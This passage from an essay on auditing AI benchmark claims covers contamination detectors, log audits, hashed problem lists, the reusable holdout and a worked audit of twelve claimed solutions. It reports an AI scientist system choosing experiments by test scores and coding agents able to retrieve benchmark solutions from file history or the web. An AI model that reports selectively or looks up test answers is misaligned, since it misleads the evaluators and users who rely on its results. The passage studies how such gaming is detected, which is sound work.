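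*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a more promising method, CoDeC, for testing whether a model was trained on a dataset as a whole. CoDeC measures how the model's confidence changes when the prompt includes other examples from the same dataset. These examples usually help with an unfamiliar dataset but can disrupt recall of a memorised one. CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, with a score of 99.9%. But it also reacts to training on related or synthetic data, so a positive result doesn't show that the test questions themselves leaked.

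A negative result from any of these detectors is weak evidence that a current reasoning model is uncontaminated, but exact recitation is still convincing evidence of contamination.

### When the developer shares its records

None of the tests for contamination can reveal how many failed attempts a developer left out, so an investigator needs the logs to find out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs help, using two "AI scientist" systems that run experiments and write papers about them.

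The researchers first checked whether the systems chose results by their test scores. They gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. One system, The AI Scientist v2, chose the top candidate 82% of the time and never chose the bottom one. The researchers then reversed the test scores but kept the training and validation scores the same. The system chose the former top candidate 31.5% of the time and the former bottom one, which now had the highest test score, 49%. A reader of the finished paper would see only the chosen experiment, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena see only the variant that a company releases.

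Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to look for four faults: selective reporting of results, leaked test data, misused metrics and badly chosen benchmarks. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Correct verdicts, selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
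| Selective reporting caught | 32% | 67% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged for it | 25% | 27% |

With only the paper, the auditor did barely better than chance. Adding the logs and code more than doubled the share of selective reporting it caught, but did not reduce false alarms. If one project in ten reported selectively, the auditor would correctly flag 6.7% of all projects and wrongly flag 24.3%, so only about 22% of its flags would be correct. It could help a human reviewer decide where to look, but it couldn't replace one. The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, mainly leaked data and misused metrics, and real cases may be harder or easier to spot.

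Logs can also reveal cheating during a test. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that agents could get the solutions to all four of its programming benchmarks, either from project history left in the files or by searching the web. The developers removed the history, then checked the agents' runs with an automatic judge and human reviewers, and found no significant cheating. Outsiders would need the logs to confirm this.

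Logs are more convincing if the developer fixed the problem list in advance, as First Proof's organisers did. A developer can prove this without revealing the problems by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the list that would change if even one word of the list did. Wohnig and colleagues propose publishing hashes of both questions and answers before a test, and signing the logs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. A hash doesn't prevent a developer from trying the problems privately beforehand, or from publishing hashes of 20 lists and later revealing only the list with the best results.

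Independent reruns can reveal some problems that logs don't show. If an outsider repeats a test with the same model, prompt and budget and gets a much lower score, the original was probably a lucky or selected run. The outsider has to repeat the failures as well as the successes, which nobody could do with Astra's ten problems. The scores may also differ because the company has changed the model since the first test, or because the model can now look up the answers.

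### The reusable holdout

A holdout wears out if developers keep asking for scores on it, since each score reveals a little about the hidden problems. In 2015 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a way to slow this down, which they called the reusable holdout. Applied to an AI benchmark, it would work like this:

1. The tester randomly splits the problems into an open set, which the developer can see, and a secret set.
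2. The developer submits a model, and the tester scores it on both sets.
3. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, which the tester varies slightly at random, the developer gets back only the open-set score.
4. If they differ by more, the developer gets the secret score with a little random noise added, and the tester deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the tester stops answering until there are new problems.

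Suppose the threshold is about three points. If a model scores 71% on the open set and 70% on the secret set, the developer receives the answer 71% and learns almost nothing new about the secret problems. If the model scores 80% and 72%, the developer receives an answer near 72% and learns that the model has overfitted to the open set.

The contestant with the coin flips would fail here. Her random answer sheets would usually score about the same on both sets, so she would learn only about the open one. The sheet she combined from them would then do well on the open set but no better than chance on the secret set, and the tester would notice the difference.

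The noise limits how much a developer can learn about any single secret problem, so the tester can answer very many requests, provided that few of them use up the budget. But the secret set has to be large, because with ten problems, one extra success moves the score by ten percentage points, and noise big enough to hide that would make the answer useless. The method also can't correct for selection effects in the original pool of problems, or for solutions leaked from elsewhere.

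### An audit of twelve solved problems

Suppose a lab announces that its model has solved 12 open problems, with a Lean proof for each, and doesn't say how many it tried. If the model tried each problem once, at $500 per attempt, the possibilities include:

| Problems tried | Success rate | 95% interval | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% | $500 |
| 100 | 12% | 6% to 20% | about $4,200 |
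| 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.1% | about $41,700 |

The intervals treat the problems as a random sample, which they probably aren't. The lab may also have solved more than 12 and published only the best, so the last two rates could be too low.

An auditor who has only the announcement can't tell which row is correct. If similar models solve about 5% of similar problems, she might guess that the lab tried around 240, but that guess would be wrong if the lab's model was better or its problems were easier.

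If she has access to the model, she can measure a solve rate herself. She picks 100 comparable open problems, publishes the list, and then runs the model once on each with the lab's budget. If it solves three, the 95% interval is 0.6% to 8.5%. That is compatible with the 1.2% in the last row but not with 12%, unless the lab's problems were easier than hers. A user may care more about this result than about the lab's missing denominator.

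With the lab's records, the auditor can count the attempts directly, but she still has to check that the logs are complete. Suppose the logs show 100 attempts of about 2 million tokens each, or 200 million in total. If the lab's computing records show that the project used 2 billion tokens, the logs account for only 10% of them, and the rest would be enough for another 900 attempts of the same size.

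She also has to separate attempts from problems, since 1,000 attempts might mean ten at each of 100 problems.

These disclosures would settle most of the questions:

- every problem the lab tried, how it chose them, and when it fixed the list
- the number of attempts at each problem, including those by earlier versions of the model
- the prompts, the budget and the rule for stopping an attempt
- the result of every attempt, including unpublished successes and partial solutions
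- the total computation for the project, so that auditors can compare it with the logs
- any help from people, and where their ideas entered the proofs
- the model's training cutoff, its access to the web, and a literature search for each of the 12 problems
- access to the same version of the model for independent reruns

A lab that is still working on the unsolved problems may not want to name them yet. It could publish the number of problems and attempts now, along with a hash of the full list, and release the names later.
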